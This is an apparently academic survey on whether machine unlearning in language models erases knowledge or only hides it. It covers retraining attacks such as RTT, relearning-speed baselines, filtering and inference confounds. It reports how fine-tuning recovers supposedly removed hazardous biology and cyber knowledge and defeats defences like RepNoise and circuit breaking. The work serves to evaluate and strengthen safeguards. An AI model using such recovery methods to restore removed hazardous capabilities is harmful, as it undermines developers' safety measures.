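Deeb and Roger designed an experiment that avoids teaching the model the answers and still allows fairly long retraining. It works as follows:

1. Collect independent facts that the model knows, and divide them at random into a training set T and a validation set V.
2. Make the model unlearn both T and V.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on T alone.
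4. Test it on V.

They call this Retraining on T, or RTT. As in Stone and Jupp's test on small networks, any held-out answers that return must come from the weights. The unlearning treated T and V alike, so if it taught the model a general tendency to withhold such facts, retraining on T should weaken that tendency for V as well. Because T can't reveal the answers in V, the researchers can retrain on hundreds of facts. In tests where the retraining text overlaps with the questions, more text makes a leak more likely.

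In principle, a developer wants the unlearning procedure U that leaves the lowest accuracy on V after the best possible attack A:

U* = argmin_U max_A E[accuracy on V of A(U(θ), T)]

If a model scores high on V after retraining on T (RTT), the information survived. A low score shows only that RTT failed to bring it out; another attack might succeed, and nobody can try them all.

Deeb and Roger ran the test on four datasets:

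- Years, which asks when major events of the twentieth century happened;
- MMLU, a set of exam questions that they grouped into ten broad subjects, with four subjects in T, one in V and five for the model to keep;
- WMDP-Deduped, 785 questions from a benchmark of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, chosen by an aggressive filter that removed similar questions and ones that test a skill;
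- Random Birthdays, which pairs invented names with random birth years and which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning.

In each run, T had 628 questions and V had 157. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The researchers limited the unlearning strength so that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell by no more than 5%. They used plain statements such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975" for the unlearning, but four-option questions for the retraining and the test. The retraining therefore did not simply restore the exact sentences that the unlearning had suppressed, which may have happened in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

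They retrained for six epochs at each of six learning rates and reported the best accuracy on V, averaged over two choices of V. To summarise the outcome, they used

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT) / (accuracy on V of the original model after RTT)

The original and unlearned models get the same retraining, so the comparison accounts for any improvement the original model gets from practicing the question format. For the three datasets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method.

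On the Years questions, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the knowledge to be kept had dropped to 25%, but accuracy on V was still high after retraining. They also retrained a model released by RMU's developers and recovered most of its lost accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions. By this test, the unlearning methods had mostly hidden what the models learned in pretraining.

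### How much of the recovery is guessing?

The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. A model that picks at random from four options gets 25% right. If the original model scores 75% after retraining, a model that has lost every fact still has a recovery rate of 25/75, or 33%. If the original scores only 50%, pure guessing gives 50%. Subtracting the chance score from both accuracies removes this effect:

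corrected rate = (A_unlearned − 0.25) / (A_original − 0.25)

If the original model scores 75%, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores 66%, and the corrected rate is 0.41 / 0.50, or 82%. If the original model scores 50%, the corrected rate is 76%. The correction lowers the recovery rate noticeably but does not change the main result.

Reporting the best score raises the chance level further. With 157 questions, a guessing model's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. Six learning rates and six epochs give 36 scores, and the best of 36 independent rounds of guessing would average about 32%. The real effect should be somewhat smaller because each epoch continues training the model from the previous one, so the scores are not independent.

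Deeb and Roger measured this level for the birthdays by applying RTT to a model that had never learned the names. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, about what lucky guessing would produce. This confirms that T contains almost no information about V in that dataset. Using 31.2% instead of 25% in the example with an original score of 75% gives a corrected recovery rate of 79%.

The other three datasets had no such baseline, because any model fit for the comparison would already have read about Juan Carlos and the other subjects. The independence of the facts in these datasets depends on the choice of questions, and it is weaker than that of random birthdays. The options for the year in which Juan Carlos became king were 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. A model that has unlearned the date but remembers that Franco died in 1975 could infer it. The 88% may therefore include some facts the models inferred,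 as well as facts the weights had kept.

### The birthdays that did not come back

On Random Birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, guessing would give a recovery rate of about 25%, and the never-trained baseline's score of 31.2% would give a rate of about 31%. The two methods' low rates therefore show little sign of surviving information, so these methods may have erased most of the birthdays.

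The RMU result also matters because the recovery rate was high on facts the researchers had checked for independence. Inference from related knowledge can't explain it, so RTT can evidently bring back facts that a model has no way to guess.

Deeb and Roger suspect that the other two methods succeeded because fine-tuning had changed the model only superficially, in ways that unlearning could easily reverse. If so, tests on invented facts make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining. But unlearning doesn't always remove fine-tuned facts. Hu and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both brought back facts about the invented authors in TOFU after gradient ascent, at least when the unlearning had not gone too far.

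The birthday result also depended on duplicate names in the data. In an early version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information after unlearning. When the researchers replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery with these two methods disappeared. The birthday dataset is also the only one of the four that the model learned through fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence for any general rule about fine-tuned facts.

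A low recovery rate could also mean that the facts were still stored and RTT failed to bring them out. To check how well RTT detects hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew where the facts were. They taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they applied gradient difference to only the second half. This left the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged, so the unlearning could only hide the birthdays. They also made the model keep other random birthdays, so the unlearning had to hide particular people's birthdays instead of birthdays in general.

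After unlearning, the model got 35% of the forgotten birthdays right and 82% of the ones it was meant to keep. RTT quickly brought the 35% back up to 83%. If the model guesses evenly among four options whenever it can't retrieve a birthday, the share it can retrieve is (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. By that measure, it could state 97% of the birthdays at first, 13% after unlearning and 77% after RTT. The test therefore found most of the hidden facts but missed about a fifth of those the model could originally state. Deeb and Roger point out that it might miss more if each fact were hidden in a different place, because retraining on T would then do little for V.

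They also tried RTT on a model protected by RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make later fine-tuning harder. Such a defence can mislead a researcher who counts relearning steps, because the model relearns slowly even if the information is still there. RTT instead tests whether the held-out answers return at all. After a wider search over learning rates and numbers of epochs, RTT brought the protected model to the same accuracy as the fine-tuned original.

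## How fast does a model learn what it never knew?

Relearning something in 50 steps is fast only if a model that never knew it would need many more. Deeb and Roger made this comparison for their random birthdays, and a model that had never seen the names scored just 31.2% after the same retraining. Several groups have now pretrained such baselines for languages, arithmetic and whole subjects, mostly with small models.

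The number of tokens a model needs to learn material it never saw varies widely between experiments. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data of four models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on papers from PubMed, a medical archive. After only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens, the models predicted such papers as well as models trained on the unfiltered data. When Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, left the biology articles out of a model's Wikipedia training set, the model needed 85 million tokens to catch up. The gap probably arises because Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered models had learned from educational web pages, so a filtered model could match them on research papers largely by picking up how such papers are written, whereas Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia throughout. No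 fixed number of tokens therefore counts as fast, and each experiment needs its own baseline from a model that never trained on the material.

### What the comparison has to hold equal

The baseline should have the same architecture and amount of training as the model under test, since larger or better-trained networks may learn any new text faster. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), for example, every model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering left less text, so training for the filtered models repeated a small part of it to reach the same total.

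The retraining data should match too, including the amount of text in each step. Each step contained about 260,000 tokens of biology in Shilov and colleagues' retraining and about 30,000 in O'Brien and colleagues', so 50 of the larger steps cover about as much text as 400 of the smaller ones.

General ability is harder to equalise. Removing knowledge often damages the rest of the model, which may then relearn slowly only because it learns poorly in general. Shilov and colleagues' removal method left their model slightly worse at general text than the filtered models, so they also retrained earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that matched its loss on general text.

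Each model needs its own learning rate search. If a researcher uses one rate for every model and it suits the baseline badly, the baseline will look slow and the other model will seem to have stored more than it did. Glarou and Jaggi gave each model the rate and schedule that reached the target with the fewest tokens.

The baseline model also has to lack the knowledge, and filtering rarely removes all of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU with several filtered models, all of 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to reach the same level, and a model trained without individual medical tokens needed 13 times as many. Ebbinghaus's savings for the same unlearned model are therefore 33% against the first baseline and 92% against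 the second. Dropping documents leaves medical sentences in texts about other subjects, so the first baseline probably had a head start. But a baseline can also be too slow if the filter removes ordinary words that the model needs for learning medicine. Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine throughout pretraining and produced a model that needed 20 times as many tokens as one trained with filtering alone.

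### Same outputs, different speeds

In the fine-tuning experiments on half-known facts, the facts that models learned fastest also started with higher probabilities, so the experiments didn't settle whether speed reveals anything that a model's outputs don't. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, removed that difference by training a model until its outputs matched those of a never-trained baseline, which they call an oracle.

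In their language experiment, they trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a baseline with the same architecture on only the English. For arithmetic, they trained a reference model with 300 million parameters on all four operations, and a baseline of the same size on only addition and subtraction, with more English text in place of the multiplication and division. Before any intervention, the arithmetic reference model answered about 87% of the questions correctly, both for the operations to be retained and for those to be removed.

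The researchers then trained the reference model to copy the baseline's probabilities for every next token, on both the material to keep and the material to lose. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the baseline gives to token i and qᵢ is the probability the copying model gives it. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and in both experiments it fell close to zero. Given Korean text, the reference model now made almost exactly the predictions of a model that had never learned Korean.

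As a control, Lee and colleagues trained a second network to copy the baseline in the same way, but from random weights, so it had no earlier knowledge of Korean or multiplication. They then retrained the converted reference model, the control and the baseline on the removed material for 500 steps, at ten learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001, and recorded each model's best result at every point.

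The converted reference model relearned Korean, multiplication and division much faster than the baseline learned them. The fresh copy learned about as fast as the baseline. The order was the same at each learning rate, so it didn't depend on the search for the best one.

The fresh copy serves as a control because copying exposed both networks to Korean text, though with the baseline's predictions as the target. If that exposure had made Korean easier to learn, the fresh copy would have learned it quickly too. Only the network that had learned Korean before was fast, so its speed must come from what its old weights still contained.

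The Korean comparison is still uneven, because the reference model had trained on twice as many tokens as the baseline even before the copying began. Some of its speed may have come from that extra training. The arithmetic comparison is fairer because both models had 1,000 steps of pretraining, though the copying then gave the reference model up to 1,000 more. Extra training seems unlikely to explain a large gap in both experiments, but a baseline trained for the same total number of steps would have settled the question.

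A network with just two weights shows how equal outputs can go with unequal speeds. Let its output be the product ab, let the right answer be 1, and let the loss be ½(ab − 1)². If b is zero, the output is zero whatever a is. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes b by

0.1 · a · (1 − ab)

With a = 1, the first step moves b to 0.1 and the output to 0.1. With a = 0.1, it moves b to 0.01 and the output to 0.001. The two networks gave identical outputs before training, yet after one step the first network's output has moved a hundred times as far. A researcher who only samples answers or reads token probabilities sees the product ab, but the speed of learning also depends on a itself.

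The Bayesian argument called for this comparison between a model that once had the knowledge and one that never did, with both starting from the same probabilities. The likelihood ratio stays well above one under these conditions, at least for languages and arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues' results with ordinary unlearning support the same conclusion, even though the unlearned model started at a disadvantage. Gradient difference raised the reference model's loss on Korean from 3.5 to more than 30 (in natural-logarithm units). Another method, which pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability, raised it only to about 12. The gradient-difference model was therefore far worse at Korean than one that guessed blindly, but it still relearned Korean faster than a fresh network that had copied its outputs.

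They also varied how much of the old weights survived. Before copying the unlearned model's outputs, they blended its weights with random noise:

θ_mixed = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is the noise, β is its scale, and α is its share of the mixture. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the models relearned more slowly. For Korean, relearning slowed roughly linearly with α, approaching the speed of a model that had never seen the language. This graded effect is hard to explain unless the old weights made relearning faster.

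### Relearning a whole subject

Shilov and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of knowledge. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with one of four ways of removing biology:

- RMU, applied to a model that had learned from everything;
- a weak filter, which left out articles labelled as biology;
- a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment;
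- their own masking method, which lets biology articles update only a small reserved group of weights and sets those weights to zero after training.

They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model with nothing removed.

| Removal method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
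| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| Masking | 350 | 92 |

The unlearned model needed about 85% fewer tokens than the filtered models. The filtered models' times are also plausible for learning biology for the first time. The full training set contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, and the filtered models had to read well over half that amount to catch up. Leaving out the neighbouring sciences as well added only 25 steps, which suggests that knowing some chemistry or medicine didn't make the biology text much quicker to learn.

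The checkpoints with equal general ability supported the result for masking. The masked model took about as many steps as the weakly filtered one, so lower general ability alone did not explain its slowness. However, its biology loss fell faster at the very beginning, before the two curves met, a difference that the finishing time alone does not show. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the method had removed some of the biology only superficially.

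O'Brien and colleagues extended the comparison to much larger models and to questions with definite answers. They filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier researchers could consistently undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps. The 305 million tokens can't be compared directly with Shilov and colleagues' 85 million as measures of how long a fact takes to learn, because the training text, target scores and models all differed.

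O'Brien and colleagues also found that test scores can easily rise without the model learning the facts being tested. On the original multiple-choice test, choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and for another version of the test they scored each answer separately. Even so, scores often went up when they trained filtered models on papers that a language model had rewritten to be false, which couldn't have taught the right answers. They suspect that the papers made the models attend to biology enough to exploit patterns in the questions. A model that never learned a fact can therefore seem to learn it from training that doesn't contain it. Without such a model as a baseline, a researcher could mistake a similar rise in scores for the recovery of stored knowledge.

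### Recovery when the training supplies no answers

The retraining in all these timing experiments included the material that the researchers had removed, but Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) retrained without it in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They used image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch, and made them forget particular photographs instead of a subject.

The main experiment used classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes. The researchers chose 500 unusual pictures of airplanes, which a classifier tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. Several unlearning methods left accuracy on these pictures at around 50%. The researchers then trained the classifiers only on the pictures that were not meant to be forgotten, and accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never seen the 500 pictures started at about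 the same level and stayed there after the same training.

The test needed unusual pictures. When the pictures were typical or chosen at random, the classifier that had never trained on them was almost always right from the start, because it had learned from similar airplanes, so the test could not show a difference. Facts that are easy to guess would cause the same problem in a language model.

Siddiqui and colleagues repeated the test with unusual pictures from all ten classes. Training the classifier that had never seen the forgotten pictures on up to 100 of them did not improve its accuracy on the others. Knowing some of the pictures therefore did not help with the rest, which is the kind of independence that matters for facts. Many of the unlearned classifiers still recovered to nearly 100% accuracy.

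What separated the unlearning methods was how far they had moved the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights,

d = √Σⱼ(θⱼ − θ′ⱼ)²

where θⱼ is a weight before unlearning and θ′ⱼ the same weight afterwards. Methods that moved the weights only slightly were the ones whose forgotten pictures came back, while those that moved them further generally resisted better. The researchers also tried models at points along the line between the two sets of weights. On the way to a classifier retrained from scratch, the loss rose to a high barrier. On the way to several of the vulnerable unlearned classifiers it did not, as if unlearning had moved them to another spot in the same valley.

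Distance from the original weights predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the barrier did. One method created a large barrier but stayed close to the original weights, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved further. Distance is still only a rough guide, since weights can change a great deal in ways unrelated to the forgotten material. The methods that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

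Yoon and colleagues state the corresponding standard for language models, which is that harmless fine-tuning should not bring the forgotten facts back in a model retrained without them. O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar test, fine-tuning their models on ordinary Wikipedia text and measuring knowledge related to biological weapons. The filtered models did not improve. Models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the internal activations that harmful text produces, quickly lost their protection. Both kinds of model were fine-tuned on the same text, so the difference can't be due to answers in that text.

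### Surviving facts or surviving features?

Korean, multiplication and biology are whole subjects rather than single facts. A model that has unlearned Korean may still have weights suited to Korean spelling, grammar and common words, and those would help it learn any Korean text, including sentences it had never read. Similarly, a surviving part of the procedure for multiplication would help a model learn problems it had never seen. Faster relearning would then be evidence that the model had once studied the subject, but little evidence about whether it had stored a particular fact.

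In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-transcription networks on German, then switched them entirely to French until they transcribed German no better than they did from scrambled input. When German training resumed, these networks reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks previously trained only on French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had started with English, a language related to German, so most of the advantage came specifically from the earlier German training.

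But the advantage depended mainly on the lowest layers, which process sound before the network has sorted it into phonemes, the units that distinguish one word from another. When the researchers swapped those layers with the ones from a French-only network, the advantage shrank more than when they swapped any others. The networks had kept something specific to German, mostly a way of processing sound. Judged by relearning speed, they had retained German, but there is little reason to think this included its words.

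The two-weight example has the same ambiguity. The surviving weight a makes learning faster whether it belongs to one fact or serves a whole subject. Lee and colleagues' fresh copy doesn't help distinguish these cases, because it lacked both the facts and the general features of Korean. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models don't help either, because they had missed both the vocabulary and the content of biology.

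For this reason the objection seems to me too strong to dismiss for these timing results.

The objection is much weaker when the retraining data contains no answers. Features that suit a subject can speed up learning from examples, but they can't supply an unguessable answer that the examples leave out. Siddiqui and colleagues' classifier that was never trained on the forgotten pictures had learned from all the retained ones, so it had every general feature those could provide, but it still did not improve on the forgotten pictures. Deeb and Roger's experiment answers the objection in the same way for language models, because random birthdays can't be guessed and most of them came back with retraining after RMU.

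Researchers could also use learning speed to test whether a model stores individual facts, by adapting the shuffled-label control that Donoway and colleagues used. They could teach a model random birthdays for invented people, make it unlearn them, and then retrain one copy on the true dates and another on the same dates shuffled among the same people. Any remaining knowledge of the names, the format and the range of dates would help both copies equally. If the copy with the true dates learned faster, the weights must have kept something about which date belonged to whom. Researchers would first need to check the probabilities the model assigns to the true and shuffled dates before retraining, because some unlearning methods make the true answer less likely than the wrong ones. That would slow relearning of the true dates and could hide knowledge the model still has.

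## Could the model have inferred the fact instead of remembering it?

A model that never stored a fact may still learn it quickly, because other things it stores make the answer easy to guess. This inference confound makes fast learning weaker evidence that the fact was already stored. It can also affect tests on held-out facts, since a little training on some facts may be enough for a model to start guessing others correctly.

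A model can reach an answer it never stored by at least four routes:

- deduction from other stored facts, as when it stores who a woman's husband is and that he is a certain boy's father, and concludes that the boy is her son;
- a narrowed range of answers, since a footballer who played in the 1990s was probably born in the 1960s or 1970s;
- cues in a name, since the native language of someone called Ingrid Johansen is probably Norwegian;
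- fit with a familiar pattern, since a bird the model has never read about can probably fly.

### Facts that fit a pattern

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) found evidence that networks favour facts that fit a pattern. In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, they trained versions of BERT from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what each network had seen. One experiment used a single-layer network that was too small to memorize everything. The facts concerned groups of 250 entities that shared many attributes, much as primates share a taste for fruit, with some exceptions. When each fact appeared once in the training text, the network memorized all the facts that fit the pattern and about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, the network memorized all of them, which suggests that repetition can make up for a poor fit,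 but its accuracy on the facts that fit the pattern fell to about 90%. The experiment measured what a small network retained, but not how soon it learned each fact.

*Integration of new information in memory* (McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen, 2020) examines how quickly a network can learn something new. A small network that had learned the properties of eight plants and animals then had to learn another. The new item was either a "cardinal", which had the same properties as the robin the network had already learned, or a "penguin", which belonged with the birds but had the abilities of a fish. The analysis divides a new item into parts that lie along dimensions the network already uses, such as the difference between birds and fish, and parts that need a new dimension. The network can learn the parts along existing dimensions rapidly, but learning a new dimension takes gradual training,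 mixed with practice on the old items.

The two-weight network with output ab shows why. If a applies to a whole dimension and b links the new item to that dimension, b grows quickly once earlier learning has increased a. What the network has already learned about birds therefore speeds up its learning about cardinals, even though it has never encountered one.

McClelland and colleagues also describe an experiment in which rats took several weeks to learn where in an arena to find each of six flavours of food. The rats then learned two new pairs of flavour and place in one session. In an unfamiliar arena, six new pairs took as long as the original six had. The pairings were arbitrary, so the rats could not have guessed them, yet a familiar setting made new ones much easier to learn. Rats learn quickly with the help of the hippocampus, a brain structure with no obvious counterpart in gradient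 descent. But if something similar happens in language models, an unguessable fact could be quick to learn just because its subject is familiar. That would also explain why heavily annotated medical terms were faster to learn in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment.

A model can remember absurd text longer than plausible text. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted absurd paragraphs into the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter model, including one about mammals coming to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. They compared each paragraph with a mundane one that used the same keywords sensibly and with a jumbled one. The model remembered the absurd versions longest. After only ten showings, it could still predict some of the keywords 10,000 steps later. But the study covered five paragraphs and mainly measured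 forgetting. The mundane versions also weren't plausible answers to the same question, since the one about mammals discusses the toilet on a spaceship. Plausible answers could therefore still be faster to learn.

More recently, *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports on how the plausibility of 24 false facts affected efforts to implant them in a model by fine-tuning it on documents that treated them as true. Before training, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to each false answer compared with the true one. This measure accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts in how well the implanting worked (r² near 0.6 on most measures). The model's own plausibility ratings were a weaker predictor. As before, the outcome was how firmly the model held each fact after training, not how many steps the training took.

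A model can also learn a very implausible fact but reject it when it reasons. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models trained on statements such as that Japan's official language is Swedish. They could give the new answer when they replied immediately, but when they wrote out their reasoning first, they sometimes recalled the new fact, labelled it fictional and went back to the old answer.

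Guessing speeds up learning only when the guess is right. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models begin to make up details about unfamiliar people as soon as they have learned about the people in their training data. Fine-tuning on the unfamiliar people then takes many steps because it must first correct these confident wrong guesses.

### Guessing from the type of question

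A model can answer some questions without using the subject's name. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* uses this shortcut to explain why training on little-known facts can hide stored ones. For example, a model asked for somebody's occupation can answer "actor", which is a reasonable guess for anyone with a Wikipedia page.

The paper tests this with questions about countries, sports and occupations. Every answer in the training data was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set asked about well-known subjects, and the other about obscure ones such as Edwin Wallock, a little-known actor. None of the test questions had these answers. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model got 20.1% of them right before fine-tuning, 44.5% after training on the well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. After training on the obscure subjects, the model also paid less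 attention to the subject's name.

The paper derives this effect in a one-layer model. It defines how strongly the model stores a fact as

S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s)

where φ(s) and φ(a) are the vectors for the subject and the answer, and W is the matrix that holds the associations. S is high if the subject alone pushes the model towards the right answer. In training, the attention shifts towards whichever part of the question does more to predict the answer. For a well-stored fact that is the name. For a poorly stored one it is the type of question, and because the same type of question recurs, the shift affects every other fact of that type.

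If every occupation in the training data is "actor", the model may give the right answer for Edwin Wallock after a few steps without having learned or remembered anything about him. Someone measuring how quickly the model learns the trained facts could easily mistake this shortcut for memory. Testing on answers that never occur in the training data rules this out, because a model that had only learned to reply "actor" would not answer "painter". The rise from 20.1% to 37.4% or 44.5% is therefore fairly good evidence that the model had stored some of those facts, although names may have helped it guess a few.

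### Deduction after unlearning

Deduction is a practical problem for unlearning because a developer may remove a fact but leave behind the facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an invented family. Suppose a model has unlearned that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If it still states that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, anyone can infer the removed fact.

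Their definition uses the deductive closure of a set of facts, which is the set itself plus everything that follows from it under given rules. Let K be the facts the model stored before unlearning, R the rules, Ω the closure and U the facts that the unlearning removed. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

After the removal, it must not be possible to deduce k from the remaining facts. There may be more than one smallest set of facts to remove, because removing any one fact from a chain of deduction breaks the chain.

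To test unlearning methods against this standard, they fine-tuned four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They then tried to remove each of 55 relationships, one at a time. No method removed at least 80% of a smallest sufficient set while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. Gradient ascent came closest, but when it removed at least 80% of the set, the models kept between 62% and 77% of the other facts. Removing a single relationship could require removing more than ten facts.

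The dataset also shows how hard it is to rule out inference in a realistic test. One of its questions is who Richard Perry is to Reid Perry. Because children usually take their father's surname, the shared surname makes "father" a better guess than "husband", even if the model has stored nothing about either man.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, extended the idea to real facts and to inferences that are only probable. They chose 200 facts that each of two models knew, from a database built largely on Wikipedia, and had the models unlearn them. For each fact they then collected a supporting subgraph, meaning the related statements that the unlearned model still accepted and that linked the subject to the answer in up to three steps. They measured the model's confidence in each statement by the entropy of its replies,

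H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over "yes", "no" and "unknown". A statement entered the subgraph if the model chose "yes" and H was at most 1 bit. Another model, o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how well the subgraph supported the target fact.

Unlearning looked less effective by this standard than when the researchers asked only about the target fact. Measured effectiveness fell by at least 20% in most cases, and by over 30% in more than half of them. In one example, a model had unlearned that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still accepted that the firm was known for a company called Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. o4-mini judged that the original fact could be inferred.

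That inference is weak, since an architect can work for a property company without designing all its buildings. o4-mini's task was also easier than the one that matters for relearning, because it saw the target fact and only had to rate the support for it. Naming the architects without a hint would be much harder. Wei and colleagues also measured what a capable separate model could work out from the unlearned model's answers, rather than what the unlearned model could deduce itself.

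It is less clear whether a model makes such deductions without writing out its reasoning. Kassner and colleagues also tested this in their early experiments, using a larger BERT and rules they had built into the training text. When a relation was symmetric, as marriage is, and the model had seen a fact in one direction, it gave the unseen reverse correctly 98.4% of the time. But it also reversed almost every fact in relations that were not symmetric, so it was applying the rule indiscriminately. It got 0.01% right on deductions that combined two facts, such as leopards being faster than sheep and sheep faster than snails. Accuracy on these peaked at 76% when the researchers arranged the entities in groups that behaved alike. Larger models may well combine facts better, but one-step inferences still seem a more serious problem for a speed test than long chains, provided the model has to answer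 at once. Neither of the two unlearning studies retrained its models, so neither measures how much deduction speeds up relearning.

### Learning new facts from old ones

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, show directly that training a model on some facts can lead it to answer correctly about others it cannot have stored. They study which of a model's existing facts help it learn new ones.

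The researchers start from a relation that the model knows, such as the continent of a place, and replace each answer with a random animal. For example, if each continent gets its own animal, Paris might be paired with "crab" for Europe and Tokyo with "zebra" for Asia. The new answer for a subject u is π(e(u)), where e(u) is the original answer and π is the random renaming. The researchers fine-tune the model on some of the places, without mentioning continents or the renaming, and then ask about the rest. The prompts present the animals as emblems in a novel, so the training does not contradict anything the model knows. If the model answers "crab" for Munich, it has inferred the answer from something it knew about Munich, since it could not have remembered a pairing that the researchers had just created at random.

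They compared three quantities across 70 relations:

- generalization, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out subjects, in a wording that the training did not use;
- recall, the original model's accuracy on the original relation;
- pre-linearity, how accurately a linear classifier can read the original answer from the original model's internal activity at the subject's name.

Pre-linearity is the test score of a classifier that computes softmax(Wz + b), minus the score from always choosing the most frequent answer. The vector z is the activity compressed to 16 numbers. The classifier is trained on nine-tenths of the fine-tuning subjects and tested on the other tenth, and this is repeated until every subject has been tested once.

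The study covers 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. After 20 epochs, every model gave the right label for every training subject, in all 70 relations. Their accuracy on held-out subjects varied a great deal between relations, and pre-linearity predicted it well. The correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each model. Recall correlated less, at 0.63 to 0.74. Each measure also kept some predictive power when the researchers controlled for the other:

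| Predictor of generalization | Correlation alone | Controlling for the other predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-linearity | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

When Mehri and Schütze controlled together for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects occur in a large text corpus, pre-linearity still correlated with generalization at 0.70 to 0.82. Using animals as the labels made little difference in the one model they checked, where labels from 13 other categories gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93. They call a fact "active" if it supports this kind of learning and "inert" if the model can recall it but not build on it.

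The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. If the renaming replaced "Asia" with "zebra", a model that answers "zebra" for Munich has in effect placed Munich in Asia. The researchers translated 37,571 wrong labels back this way and credited each one to the explanations that predicted it. The classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors among subjects. The original model's top three accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

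Renaming the answers doesn't change how well a linear classifier can separate them, so pre-linearity also measures how well a simple classifier would learn the animal labels from the original model's activity. Fine-tuning apparently relies on much the same information, which makes the strong correlation less surprising. The study doesn't establish that linear structure causes the generalization, because the researchers did not alter that structure in any model. It also records accuracy only after 20 epochs, so it doesn't show whether models learn facts built on active knowledge any faster.

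The animal labels show that a model can answer held-out questions correctly without having already stored the answers. After training on half of the pairs, it could answer the other half even though its weights had previously contained only the continents. The same could happen with real relations such as native language, where the answers follow groupings the model already knows. Random birthdays avoid this problem because people who share a birth year have nothing else in common. Pre-linearity could help identify in advance the relations that allow such inference, though a readable answer may itself be a stored fact.

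### What each control leaves open

Random facts are the hardest to guess, and arbitrary identifiers come close. But researchers usually want to test real facts, which are seldom random. The rats' quick learning in a familiar arena also suggests that fast learning doesn't always show a fact was already stored, even when it couldn't have been guessed. A model might learn a random birthday faster for a famous person than for an unknown one, even if it has stored neither date, so researchers need to compare subjects that are equally familiar to the model.

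If the facts are independent, the model can't infer the held-out answers from the training set. It could still infer them from knowledge outside both sets, as it might infer the year of Juan Carlos's accession from the year of Franco's death. To rule that out, a researcher would have to show that each held-out fact can't be deduced from the rest of what the model knows. Nobody can list everything a large model knows, and the check would miss inferences that are only probable.

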